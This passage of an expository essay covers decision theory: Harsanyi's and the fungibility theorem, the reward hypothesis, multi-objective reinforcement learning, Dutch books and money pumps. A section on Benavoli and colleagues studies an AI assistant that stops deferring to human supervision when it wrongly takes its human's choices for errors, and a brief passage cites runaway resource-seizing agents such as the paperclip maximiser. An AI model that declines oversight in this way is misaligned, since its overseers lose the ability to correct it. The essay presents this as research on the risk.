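Unanimity is a strong condition because it covers gambles. Suppose one plan for the year scores 10 for career and 10 for family. Two others score (20, 0) and (0, 20), and she finds those two equally good. A fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 10 for each aim, the same as the balanced plan, so by unanimity she must be indifferent between the toss and the balanced plan. But a toss between two equally good plans is as good as either one, so she cannot prefer the balanced plan to giving everything to her career.

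Someone who wants a balanced life will probably not accept this. She might reject unanimity for gambles, because the toss guarantees a lopsided year, which the balanced plan rules out. Or she might count balance as a further aim. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests something similar for a person who prefers steady pleasure to wild swings. With balance on the list, a weighted sum can fit her preferences again. But if she may add any aim that makes the sum fit, the theorem hardly constrains her, since she could list her overall utility as her only aim and the sum would have one term. The theorem constrains her only if she can say what her aims are before she knows how she wants to combine them.

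### The fungibility theorem

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent already satisfies the axioms. An online essay, *A fungibility theorem*, presents a result for agents that don't, and credits it to Stuart Armstrong. The result starts with a finite list of aims and a set of policies. A policy specifies what the agent will do, over its whole life, after every possible series of observations. Each policy has an expected score on every aim. The agent can also choose between two policies at random, and by setting the odds it can get any weighted average of their expected scores.

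The theorem is that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the expected scores, with no negative weights. (At least one weight must be positive, or the claim would be trivial.)

*Proof of fungibility theorem* uses a separating hyperplane, which is a line when there are two aims. Each policy is a point (x, y), where x is its score on the first aim and y its score on the second. Because the agent can randomise, the points form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. If a policy P is Pareto-optimal, the region contains no points in the quadrant above and to the right of P, since those would beat it on both aims. The quadrant is also convex, and a straight line can always be drawn between two convex regions that don't overlap. Here the line passes through P, and it can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant.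 All the points on such a line have the same value of w₁x + w₂y, for some weights that are not negative. The whole region lies on or below the line, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than P.

The ratio of the weights works as a price. Suppose someone pays £30 on Monday to save an hour, and on Tuesday spends an extra hour to save £10. She has lost £20 and gained no time. Any single price for an hour would have prevented this. At £20 she would have refused both trades, and at £40 she would have made only the first. Wanting more money and more time gives her a reason to settle on some price, even if she has never heard of the axioms.

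The theorem doesn't determine what price she should put on an hour, since both 1p and £1,000 pass the test. It also doesn't guarantee that a Pareto-optimal policy exists, although one does if the region is closed and bounded. Where the edge of the region is straight, many policies tie for the highest weighted sum, so the weights alone don't determine a choice.

Readers of the essay raised a more serious objection, that each of an agent's choices might be Pareto-optimal but need different weights. Consider an agent that always picks the highest product of two expected scores, x for the first aim and y for the second. If it can have any scores with x + y = 10, it takes (5, 5), which fits only equal weights. If it can have any scores with 2x + y = 10, it takes (2.5, 5), which fits only if the first aim counts twice as much as the second, so no single weighted sum gives both choices.

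The reply is that such an agent does badly over its whole life. If it faces both problems, it ends up with totals of 7.5 and 10, when it could have had 8 and 11 by taking (7, 3) in the first problem and (1, 8) in the second. This reply works if the agent cares about its totals and settles its policy before it learns which problems it will face. According to an addendum to the essay, however, the weights that would improve on an agent's present policy depend on its beliefs, and it isn't clear whether the agent should use its current beliefs or its earlier ones.

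### A compromise that no weights pick

Suppose an agent has three options, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two aims. None is better than another on both aims. With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so an agent that maximises a weighted sum never picks (4, 4). The products of the scores are 0, 0 and 16, so an agent that maximises the product picks (4, 4).

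If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two options, its average scores are (5, 5), which beat (4, 4) on both aims and have a product of 25. But the actual result is always (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the product is 0 either way. Multiplying the averages therefore favours the toss, while averaging the products favours (4, 4).

*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both ways of judging. A patient who must trade off the chance of a cure against side effects cares about her own result, not the average over all patients. A commuter can reasonably judge a route by its average travel time, even if an accident occasionally makes it very slow.

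Each way of using the product breaks one of Harsanyi's premises. An agent that multiplies the scores in each actual result satisfies the four axioms, with the product as its utility function. But it violates unanimity, because it prefers (4, 4) to the toss even though the toss has a higher expected score on both aims. An agent that multiplies the average scores prefers the toss, as unanimity requires. But it violates the axioms, because it values (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 0 and a toss between them at 25. No agent that satisfies the axioms can prefer a toss between two equally good options to both of them.

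The example is therefore consistent with both theorems. It shows what an agent has to give up to choose the compromise. For the patient, unanimity about averages seems the easier premise to drop.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. This idea, known as the reward hypothesis, is stronger than the claim that an agent has a utility function. A utility function may assign a number to an agent's entire history, but the reward hypothesis requires that number to be a sum of rewards that arrive step by step.

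Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals qualify. They treat a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions of finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms already give each history a utility, and one could define the reward for each step as the amount it adds. But that reward might depend on everything that had happened before. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Write t·A for history A with the step t placed in front of it. Given the other axioms, the new one amounts to this:

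u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Here γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step t but not on A or B. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

and they have also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

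*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example of a preference that would violate the fifth axiom. Someone likes a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. She prefers wine tomorrow to no wine tomorrow, unless she has wine today, in which case she prefers no wine tomorrow. Adding the step "wine today" reverses her preference, which no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can do. The fix is to include in the description of each day whether she had wine the day before. The reward can then be positive for wine after a day without it and negative for wine on a second day in a row.

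*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) distinguishes two conditions on an agent's preferences, memorylessness and additivity. Preferences are memoryless if the agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures from its current state. This condition gives each step both a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. For example, suppose a square in a board game halves all later points. The best way to play on from that square is the same with or without the penalty, so the preferences are memoryless. But a player loses more points by landing there if she would have gone on to score more, so no fixed reward for the square can represent the penalty. A plain sum of rewards requires additivity, a stronger axiom that sets every multiplier to 1.

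They also point out that the hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a fixed behaviour that depends on the current state, because the designer can give a reward of 1 for the prescribed action and −1 for anything else. The axioms matter when a goal also includes how much better one imperfect result is than another.

Some common ways of handling several aims violate these axioms. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest average profit it can make while keeping its average emissions at or below 10 units. Plan A earns £50 with emissions of 10, and plan B earns £100 with emissions of 14. The firm prefers A, since B breaks the limit. Now suppose the firm will follow a third plan, which earns £20 with emissions of 6, half the time. Using A for the other half gives averages of £35 and 8 units. Using B instead gives £60 and 10 units, which is more profitable and within the limit, so the firm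 now prefers B. This reversal violates Independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints on averages can fall outside the reward hypothesis. Their theorem leaves open whether the firm should give up its limit or the axiom.

### One reward or several

A year earlier, four DeepMind researchers, including Sutton, had made the bolder suggestion in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021) that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels away.

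Their best argument is that an agent can learn from a single reward how to combine its abilities. A designer who sets a separate goal for each ability still has to work out how the abilities fit together. The program AlphaZero learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In learning to win, it learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence without anyone choosing weights for them.

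But territory and influence matter in Go only as means to winning, so the probability of winning determines how to trade them off. A self-driving taxi's safety and punctuality don't both serve some further goal that its designer can measure. For cases like this, Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case, and argue that a solution to the general problem would cover it. Sutton apparently went further. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an opposing forum post, reports him as saying in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

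Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar reward is the special case, not the general one, as Silver and colleagues claim. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that can handle several rewards can also handle one, but not vice versa. They also object that weighted sums miss compromises like (4, 4), and that a scalar can't represent a lexicographic ordering, in which one aim has absolute priority.

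The objection about compromises counts against weighted sums more than against scalar rewards. If actual results matter, a designer can let the agent keep a running total for each aim and give it the product of the totals as a single reward at the end, which leads it to choose (4, 4). The objection holds if the agent instead applies the product to its averages, because its preferences then violate the axioms.

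Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can put off responding to hunger for hours or days, and its brain's exchange rate between food and water changes with hunger and thirst. This is good evidence that animals don't use fixed weights. But changing exchange rates don't rule out a single utility function, which can give food a higher value when the animal is hungry, as long as hunger is part of the outcome.

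Their argument about changing goals is stronger. Suppose a household robot gets rewards for cleanliness and quiet, but sees only the total. A total of 7 might mean 7 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, or the reverse. When its owners have a baby and quiet becomes much more important, the robot can't tell which of its old habits to keep. If it had learned about the two rewards separately, it could apply the new weights to what it already knew. Separate scores also help people diagnose a bad decision, because they can see which aim the system sacrificed and what it would have done with different weights.

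Safety is another concern. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent, rewarded for each round pebble it collects, that eventually invents technologies and founds a corporation to get more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment of a superintelligent AI that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They would rather designers wrote safety and ethics explicitly into the objectives, although they admit this wouldn't guarantee control over a superhuman system.

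### When to combine the aims

Both sides accept that something has to settle the trade-offs before the agent acts. Vamplew and colleagues' own proposal includes a utility function or similar mechanism to do this. *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?* (Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) states that the utility a user gets from a policy is scalar. The practical question is whether the designer can combine the aims before the system learns or plans. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes three situations in which combining them beforehand is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

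Several aims can't be combined into one number when nobody knows the weights yet. For example, a public transport system may want to reduce both delays and pollution, and have to buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Suppose one timetable causes delays worth £10,000 a day and emits 100 tonnes, and another causes delays worth £12,000 and emits 60 tonnes. The first is cheaper when credits cost less than £50 a tonne, and the second when they cost more. If planning takes weeks, the operator should compute a set of timetables in advance that includes a best one for every price, then pick from it each morning. Finding the whole set takes more work than finding one timetable, but the operator has to do it only once.

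Combining several aims into one number is infeasible when the users can't state their weights at all. A new railway line might speed up the network but spoil a beautiful view. One could put a price on the view by measuring how much house prices fall, but people often find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual plans. Setting weights is even harder for a committee whose members disagree. In such cases, the system's job is to discard the plans that wouldn't be best under any weights and let people choose from the rest.

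In the third situation, the designer knows the scalarisation, but it is not a weighted sum. One value per state is not enough, as with the agent that judged a plan by the smaller of its two totals. The agent can remember its running totals, but this may create so many states that the problem becomes intractable. A method designed for several objectives may do better, even though only one policy is needed.

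*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) extends the list to six. The additions include one for utility functions that change over time and one for systems whose users review the results and then adjust their preferences.

These are good reasons to delay scalarisation, and they are compatible with having a single utility function. The transport operator has one as soon as it knows the day's price. The committee may never have one, and choosing a plan from the list doesn't show that it does.

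### Incomparable goals and forced choices

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to the reward hypothesis because a scalar reward presupposes Completeness. A designer who writes one down has already assumed that every pair of outcomes is comparable. Some people think happiness and justice can't be compared. Abel and colleagues don't reject scalar rewards, but they want designers to know what they give up by using them and to consider other ways of describing goals.

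They say that a scalar reward rules out both incomparable and incommensurable goals. It does rule out incomparable ones, like those of Sartre's young man, but preferences between gambles can supply a common unit for goals that lack one. (Whether preferential gaps expose an agent to losses is a separate question.)

A designer may also make people's preferences look complete by the way she collects data. Developers often train language models on human preferences by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer, and then use the reward model to adjust the language model. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the people comparing the answers usually have no way to say that the two are incomparable.

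They model someone who judges answers by two utility functions and has no settled weights for them. When she has to choose, she combines the two with weights that vary a little each time. She always picks an answer that is better on both, but when the two utilities conflict, her choice may change from one day to the next. She is consistent about each aim, but anyone who assumes she has a single utility function will think she is making random errors.

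For example, suppose answer X scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for caution, Y scores 2 and 8, and X+, a slightly better version of X, scores 8.1 and 2.1. Her weight on helpfulness is normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest of the weight goes to caution. She always picks X+ over X, but picks X+ over Y only about 53% of the time. At her average weights, X and Y are both worth 5 and X+ is worth 5.1, so X+ is ahead by 0.1 in both comparisons. A model with one utility per answer and the same amount of noise in every comparison can't explain why she is certain in one case and almost evenly split in the other.

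Benavoli and colleagues show that this mistake could make an AI assistant less likely to accept supervision. In their model, the assistant can act immediately, do nothing or defer to a human whose preferences it has learned from her choices. If the human is rational, deferring is always at least as good for the assistant as acting alone. If she seems to make errors, an assistant that treats its estimate of her utilities as certain will never defer, because it expects her to choose worse than it would. Forced choices make a rational person with conflicting aims seem to make errors. When she can report that two options are incomparable, and the assistant learns a separate utility for each aim, acting alone is no longer better than deferring to her.

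## Dutch books: sure losses from inconsistent beliefs

With coins and dice, an agent may know the probabilities it needs to calculate expected utilities, but for most decisions it has to use its own credences. Dutch book arguments are meant to show that these credences should obey the laws of probability.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker offers her two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she pays 60 cents for each, she spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. If both credences are 0.4 instead, the bookmaker can buy both tickets from her for 80 cents in total, and she again loses 20 cents because she has to pay out $1.

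### The theorem and its converse

The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in 1926 that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in 1937. Three laws matter here:

- No proposition has a negative probability.
- A logical truth has probability 1.
- If two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

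The Dutch book theorem states that if an agent's betting prices break any of these laws, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses money whatever happens. Let p(E) be the agent's price for a $1 ticket on E, and let b(E) be the number of these tickets it buys, with a negative number if it sells. Apart from the choice of sign, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines a Dutch book as a choice of the numbers b(E) that makes

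Σ b(E) · [1_E(ω) − p(E)]

negative in every possible state ω. Here 1_E(ω) is 1 if E is true in ω and 0 if it is false.

Violations of the third law lead to the least obvious Dutch books. Suppose a commuter has a credence of 0.3 that her train will be early, 0.3 that it will be exactly on time, and 0.7 that it will be either early or exactly on time. The bookmaker buys a ticket on each of the first two claims from her for 30 cents and sells her a ticket on the third for 70 cents, which leaves her 10 cents down. If the train is late, none of the tickets pays. If it isn't, she collects $1 on the ticket she bought and pays $1 on one of those she sold, so she loses 10 cents in either case.

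When there are finitely many possibilities, geometry explains why such bets always exist. In the rain example, the two tickets are worth (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The credences that obey the laws of probability are the points on the straight line between these two. Her credences, (0.6, 0.6), lie beyond that line, so another line, such as x + y = 1.1, can separate them from it, as in the proof of the fungibility theorem. The slope of the separating line gives the mixture of tickets the bookmaker should sell her, one of each, which costs her 1.2 but is worth only 1 whether or not it rains.

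*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) turns a proof of this kind into an algorithm that checks a finite set of credences and, if they are inconsistent, produces the bets that exploit them. Financiers can use the same mathematics to determine when market prices leave no opportunity for a risk-free profit. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a 2015 proof that, when the stake on each bet is limited, the largest sure loss equals the distance from the agent's credences to the nearest consistent ones. With a limit of one $1 ticket on each proposition, our bettor's largest sure loss is 20 cents, and she would have to change her credences by a total of 0.2 to make them consistent.

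This gives her a reason to change her credences only if consistent ones would protect her. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that people who break a given rule will eventually die, but that this is no reason to obey it, because people who obey it will die too. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, shows that if an agent's betting prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

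If an agent's credences are probabilities, no set of bets at the agent's own prices can lose money in every state. Each bet has an expected value of zero by the agent's credences. Because those credences are probabilities, the expected value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate expected values, which is also zero. A set that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value.

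### Changing credences over time

The converse theorem covers only bets placed at one time. An agent whose credences are consistent at every moment can still face a sure loss because of how it changes them.

The standard rule for learning is conditionalisation. An agent that learns T, and nothing more, should set its new credence in S to its old conditional credence, P(S | T) = P(S and T) / P(T). David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to update in any other way, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. The numbers below come from William Talbott's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplement on the subject.

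Suppose a traveller will hear a weather forecast tomorrow morning. She gives a 20% chance to a storm warning, and a 10% chance to a storm warning followed by the cancellation of her ferry. Her conditional credence in a cancellation, given a warning, is therefore 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. But she plans to raise her credence to 0.6 if she hears a warning. A bookmaker who knows this arranges three bets:

1. Today, she buys a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if there is a warning.
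2. Today, she sells a $1 ticket on a cancellation for 50 cents, on the understanding that she will refund the price if there is no warning.
3. If there is a warning, she buys a $1 ticket on a cancellation for 60 cents.

All three prices are fair by her credences at the time. Here are her gains and losses in cents:

| | No warning | Warning, ferry cancelled | Warning, ferry sails |
|---|---|---|---|
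| Bet 1 | −2 | +8 | +8 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −50 | +50 |
| Bet 3 | – | +40 | −60 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If there is a warning, she buys back for 60 cents what she sold for 50. The first bet spreads that 10-cent loss over both forecasts, so she loses the same amount with or without a warning. For $1 tickets, the sure loss in dollars is the difference between the planned credence and the conditional one, multiplied by the probability of the evidence. Here that is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 2 cents. If her planned credence were below 0.5, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that agents that conditionalise are safe from books of this kind.

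The argument applies to plans for responding to evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has no strategy against someone without such a plan. She might hear the warning, think again and arrive at 0.6, but the bookmaker could not have known the day before which bets to place.

The possible pieces of evidence must also exclude one another. Suppose one of three flats is vacant, a tenant thinks each equally likely, and the landlord will tell her either that it isn't flat 1 or that it isn't flat 3. Conditionalising on either statement raises her credence in flat 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket on flat 2 from her for 33 cents today and sell it back for 50 cents tomorrow. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that people who conditionalise on overlapping evidence can be exploited in this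 way. The tenant is safe if she conditionalises on which of the two statements the landlord made, since he makes only one.

A loss over time doesn't always reveal a mistake. In an example of David Christensen's, someone has taken a drug that will convince her in an hour that she can fly. She is right to think now that she won't be able to fly, even if she comes to believe that she can. But in an hour she will pay more for a bet that she can fly than she now thinks it is worth, so a bookmaker who deals with her at both times can make a certain profit.

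### Do credences set prices?

The step from credences to prices is open to doubt even at a single time. Someone might pay at most 40 cents for either of the rain tickets and sell either for no less than 60. These prices don't expose her to a sure loss, because buying both tickets costs her at most 80 cents and selling both brings in at least $1.20. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) describes a general result that agents with separate buying and selling prices are safe from sure loss if the prices satisfy some mild conditions. Avoiding sure loss therefore doesn't require the single exact credence in each proposition that an expected-utility calculation uses.

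Brian Hedden raised a different objection in 2013. Our first bettor, with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, has no clear reason to pay 60 cents for a ticket. If she buys one for x dollars, she gains 1 − x if it pays and loses x if it doesn't. Weighted by her credences, the purchase is worth 0.6(1 − x) − 0.6x, which is positive only if x is less than 0.5. If she maximises expected value, she pays at most 50 cents for each ticket and avoids the sure loss. In *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, Wroński and Godziszewski describe a class of agents that they argue are immune to the classical Dutch book argument.

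Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, replies that such agents can still choose options that are worse whatever happens. Suppose the bettor can choose between $10 for certain and a ticket that pays $9 if it rains and $9.50 if it doesn't. She values the $10 at 10, because she is certain to get it. She values the ticket at 0.6 × 9 + 0.6 × 9.5 = 11.1, so she takes the ticket, which pays less than $10 whether or not it rains.

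Pettigrew proves that an expected-utility maximiser always prefers an option that is better in every state if and only if its credences are probabilities, or probabilities all multiplied by the same positive number less than 1. He uses an ordinary bet to rule out the scaled-down versions. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth, and 0 in its negation, should be willing to sell a $1 ticket on it for 90 cents, and will lose 10 cents because the ticket is certain to pay. This version of the argument seems more convincing than the original, at least for agents that already maximise expected utility, but it doesn't give other agents a reason to start doing so.

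### Money and packages

Betting prices measure credences only if each extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor. Hájek's counterexample is someone who needs $1 to catch a bus home and will accept terrible odds for a chance of getting it. Keeping the stakes small helps, although Ramsey noted that people may not bother with small bets.

The other remedy is to set the bets' stakes in utility. But the usual constructions of utility start with preferences that already satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, or Savage's. Hájek observes that Ramsey's own theorem of this kind yields probabilities as well as utilities, which would make the Dutch book unnecessary. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, similarly worries that asking what fraction of a unit of utility someone would give up for a bet makes sense only if she is already close to being an expected-utility maximiser.

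Even with suitable prices, someone who would accept each bet by itself might not accept them all together. Concluding that they would requires the package principle, which states that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample is a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. She might risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance to buy a newspaper, but refuse to make both bets because she might have to walk home.

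Measuring the stakes in utility solves the bus fare problem, but bets can affect each other in other ways. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. If she hates his betting on politics, placing a bet on Labour makes a bet on her mood less attractive. Wolfgang Schwarz therefore adds the condition that buying one bet must not change the expected utility of the next.

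Packages of infinitely many bets are more of a problem. In a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as many as she can get, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off taking any given piece as well, but if she takes them all she is expelled. Being open to a sure loss from infinitely many bets is therefore poor evidence of irrationality.

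For finite books, the problem is that accepting the package principle nearly amounts to assuming the third law of probability. The commuter's ticket on "early or on time" pays exactly what the separate tickets on "early" and "on time" pay together. If a package must cost the sum of its parts, the price of the first ticket must equal the sum of the other two prices. Someone who doubts that these prices must add up has no reason to accept the package principle.

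### A loss that may never happen

Most people never meet a bookmaker who is out to exploit them, and those who do can refuse to bet. Hájek compares the Dutch book argument to a warning that if you go to Venice, you could die a painful death there. Whether this is a reason to stay at home depends on how likely such a death is.

Inconsistent credences also allow sure gains. If our first bettor instead sells the two rain tickets for 60 cents each, she makes 20 cents whatever happens. Hájek answers this by supposing that agents accept bets that look fair or better than fair. Someone with consistent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then also sell the tickets for 60 cents each and make the same sure gain, but only the inconsistent bettor can suffer the sure loss.

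Ramsey seems to have answered this whole line of objection better, by treating the loss as only a sign of an inconsistency. The commuter values the "early or on time" ticket at 70 cents and the equivalent pair of tickets at 60. Her choices depend on how the bookmaker describes the options, which is a defect even if she never bets. Brad Armendt calls this defect "divided-mind inconsistency".

This explains why the commuter's credences look wrong, but only to someone who accepts the package principle. It also works less well for the second law, because the laws of probability are an ideal for agents that know every logical truth. Someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof might be 90% confident that it is true. She would sell a $1 ticket on it for 90 cents and be certain to lose. She would lose because she lacks a piece of mathematics, not because she values one thing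 in two ways, and 90% may be a sensible response to what she knows.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the inconsistency lies in the beliefs alone. Christensen's 1996 article *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* argues that it does. A later version of his argument considers an agent that values only money, and every dollar equally. If its credences imply that bets certain to lose are acceptable, he argues, the credences are defective, and they would be just as defective in anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that credences don't imply that any bet is acceptable without preferences to go with them. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* instead counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the sentences involved. The argument for the laws of probability succeeds on that test, but Mahtani leaves open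 whether the argument for conditionalisation does.

### Probabilities without a utility function

Dutch book arguments concern only the probabilities in an expected utility. If they succeed, they show that an agent's credences must be probabilities, but not that the agent has a utility function or should rank options by expected utility. Sartre's young man could have consistent credences about how the war will go and still have a preferential gap between fighting and staying with his mother. Someone who judges every gamble by its worst result could also have consistent credences. She would pay nothing for either rain ticket, so nobody could sell her a losing pair.

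Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes expected utility and probability as "a package deal". In his account, a large family of theorems shows that agents which avoid self-defeating behaviour must look as if they have both. The Dutch book theorem supports only the claim about probability.

### The complete class theorem

A theorem that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald comes closer to what Yudkowsky wants, because it concerns choices instead of credences. Carlsmith illustrates it with a farmer who values each apple at 1 and carrots at nothing. She may be on a normal farm or on a weird one where apple seeds grow into carrots and carrot seeds into apples, and she can't tell which. Her utilities are:

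| | Normal farm | Weird farm |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

She can also choose at random. If she plants apples with probability q and carrots otherwise, she expects 10q apples on a normal farm and 5(1 − q) on a weird one. None of these policies dominates another, but each dominates doing nothing.

By the complete class theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible world a positive chance. This version of the theorem assumes finitely many worlds, observations and actions. In the example, every mixture of the two crops maximises expected utility if the normal farm has probability 1/3 and the weird one has probability 2/3, because every mixture then has the same expected utility, (1/3) × 10q + (2/3) × 5(1 − q) = 10/3.

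One direction of the proof is easy, because if another policy did better in some world and worse in none, it would have a higher expected utility for any such probabilities. The other direction uses the same separating line as the fungibility theorem, with possible worlds in place of aims, and the slope of the line gives the probabilities.

These probabilities need not be the farmer's own credences. Suppose she is 99% sure that the farm is normal but plants carrots anyway. Her expected utility is 0.05, whereas planting apples would have given her 9.9. Her policy is still undominated, because nothing else does as well on a weird farm. Carlsmith adds that if the possible worlds are strange enough, almost anything is undominated. For example, stabbing yourself in the eye with a pencil would be undominated if, in one possible world, the gods gave their greatest reward only to people who did it.

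The theorem also makes substantial assumptions. It averages utilities whenever the farmer randomises, so it assumes expected utility for known chances and extends it to unknown ones. Comparing policies also requires a utility for every outcome, which presupposes that her preferences are complete and transitive.

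## Money pumps against cyclic preferences

A Dutch book turns inconsistent credences into a sure loss. A money pump does something similar with inconsistent preferences, and it works even when nothing is uncertain. The first example appeared in 1955, in an article by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean has three contracts on his desk:

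| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

A professor is about to sign contract A. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the preferred post is more prestigious and pays only $500 less. But she prefers C to A, because A pays $1,000 less, which is too much to give up for prestige. The dean knows this and offers to replace A with C for $20, and she accepts. She then pays another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. She is back to contract A but $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her C again.

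Her preferences are cyclic, so they violate Transitivity. She might have them without being confused, by following the rule of taking the more prestigious post unless the other pays at least $1,000 more.

### Why a utility function keeps her safe

Suppose the professor scores the contracts instead. She counts each dollar as 1 point, and adds 800 for a full professorship and 400 for an associate one. A, B and C then score 5,800, 5,900 and 6,000. She pays $20 to exchange A for C, which leaves her at 5,980, and refuses any further trades. The dean has made $20, but the professor is 180 points better off on her own scale.

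She would be just as safe with any other scores. She accepts a swap only if her new position, including the money she has left, scores at least as high as the old one, so her score never falls, however many swaps she makes. No series of swaps can take her from A to A with $60 less, because A with $60 less scores lower.

An ordinal utility function is enough to protect against these money pumps, because the argument depends only on which of two positions has higher utility. It doesn't involve averaging utilities, so it doesn't need Independence or Continuity. The function must stay the same throughout, however. Someone whose tastes changed between offers could pay to move from A to B and then pay again to move back, but money-pump arguments are about agents with fixed preferences.

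Protection from money pumps doesn't determine what an agent should value. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with three pizza toppings, which have at least six consistent rankings, any one of which would prevent the loss.

### Looking ahead

The professor treats each swap as if it were her last choice, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. If the dean doesn't tell her about the later offers in advance, her loss may show only that he knew more than she did. A money pump reveals a fault in her preferences only if it would work on someone who knows the whole scheme from the start.

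For this purpose the dean needs only one payment. Let A− be contract A with $20 less. He plans three offers, and the meeting ends as soon as she refuses one:

1. She can swap A for C.
2. She can then swap C for B.
3. She can then swap B for A−.

We assume she prefers A− to B and C to A−. More generally, the argument assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up some amount, however small, to get it. Without this premise, she could avoid the pump by refusing to pay for anything.

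She can now use backward induction, which means predicting her last choice first and working back. At the third offer, she would take A− over B. Swapping at the second offer would therefore lead to A−, so she would prefer to keep C. Swapping at the first offer therefore leads to C, which she prefers to A. She makes that one free swap, then stops and pays the dean nothing.

The prediction about the third offer depends on a principle called Decision-Tree Separability, which states that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it. By the third offer she can no longer keep A for free. Only A− and B are left, and she prefers A−. (Defenders of resolute choice, who would have her adopt a plan and keep to it, reject this principle.)

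A plan gives her no protection if she ignores whether she will follow it. Gustafsson calls this approach naive choice. She might decide to make two swaps and stop at B, but when she holds B and the dean offers her A for $20, she will prefer to pay.

Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump in 2000 that works even on agents who use backward induction. The dean is now persistent. He makes exactly three offers, and if she refuses one, he repeats it at the next stage. The table shows which contract she ends up with, given what she holds and how many offers are left.

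| Offers left | Holding A | Holding C | Holding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | C | B | A− |
| Two | B | A− | – |
| Three | A− | – | – |

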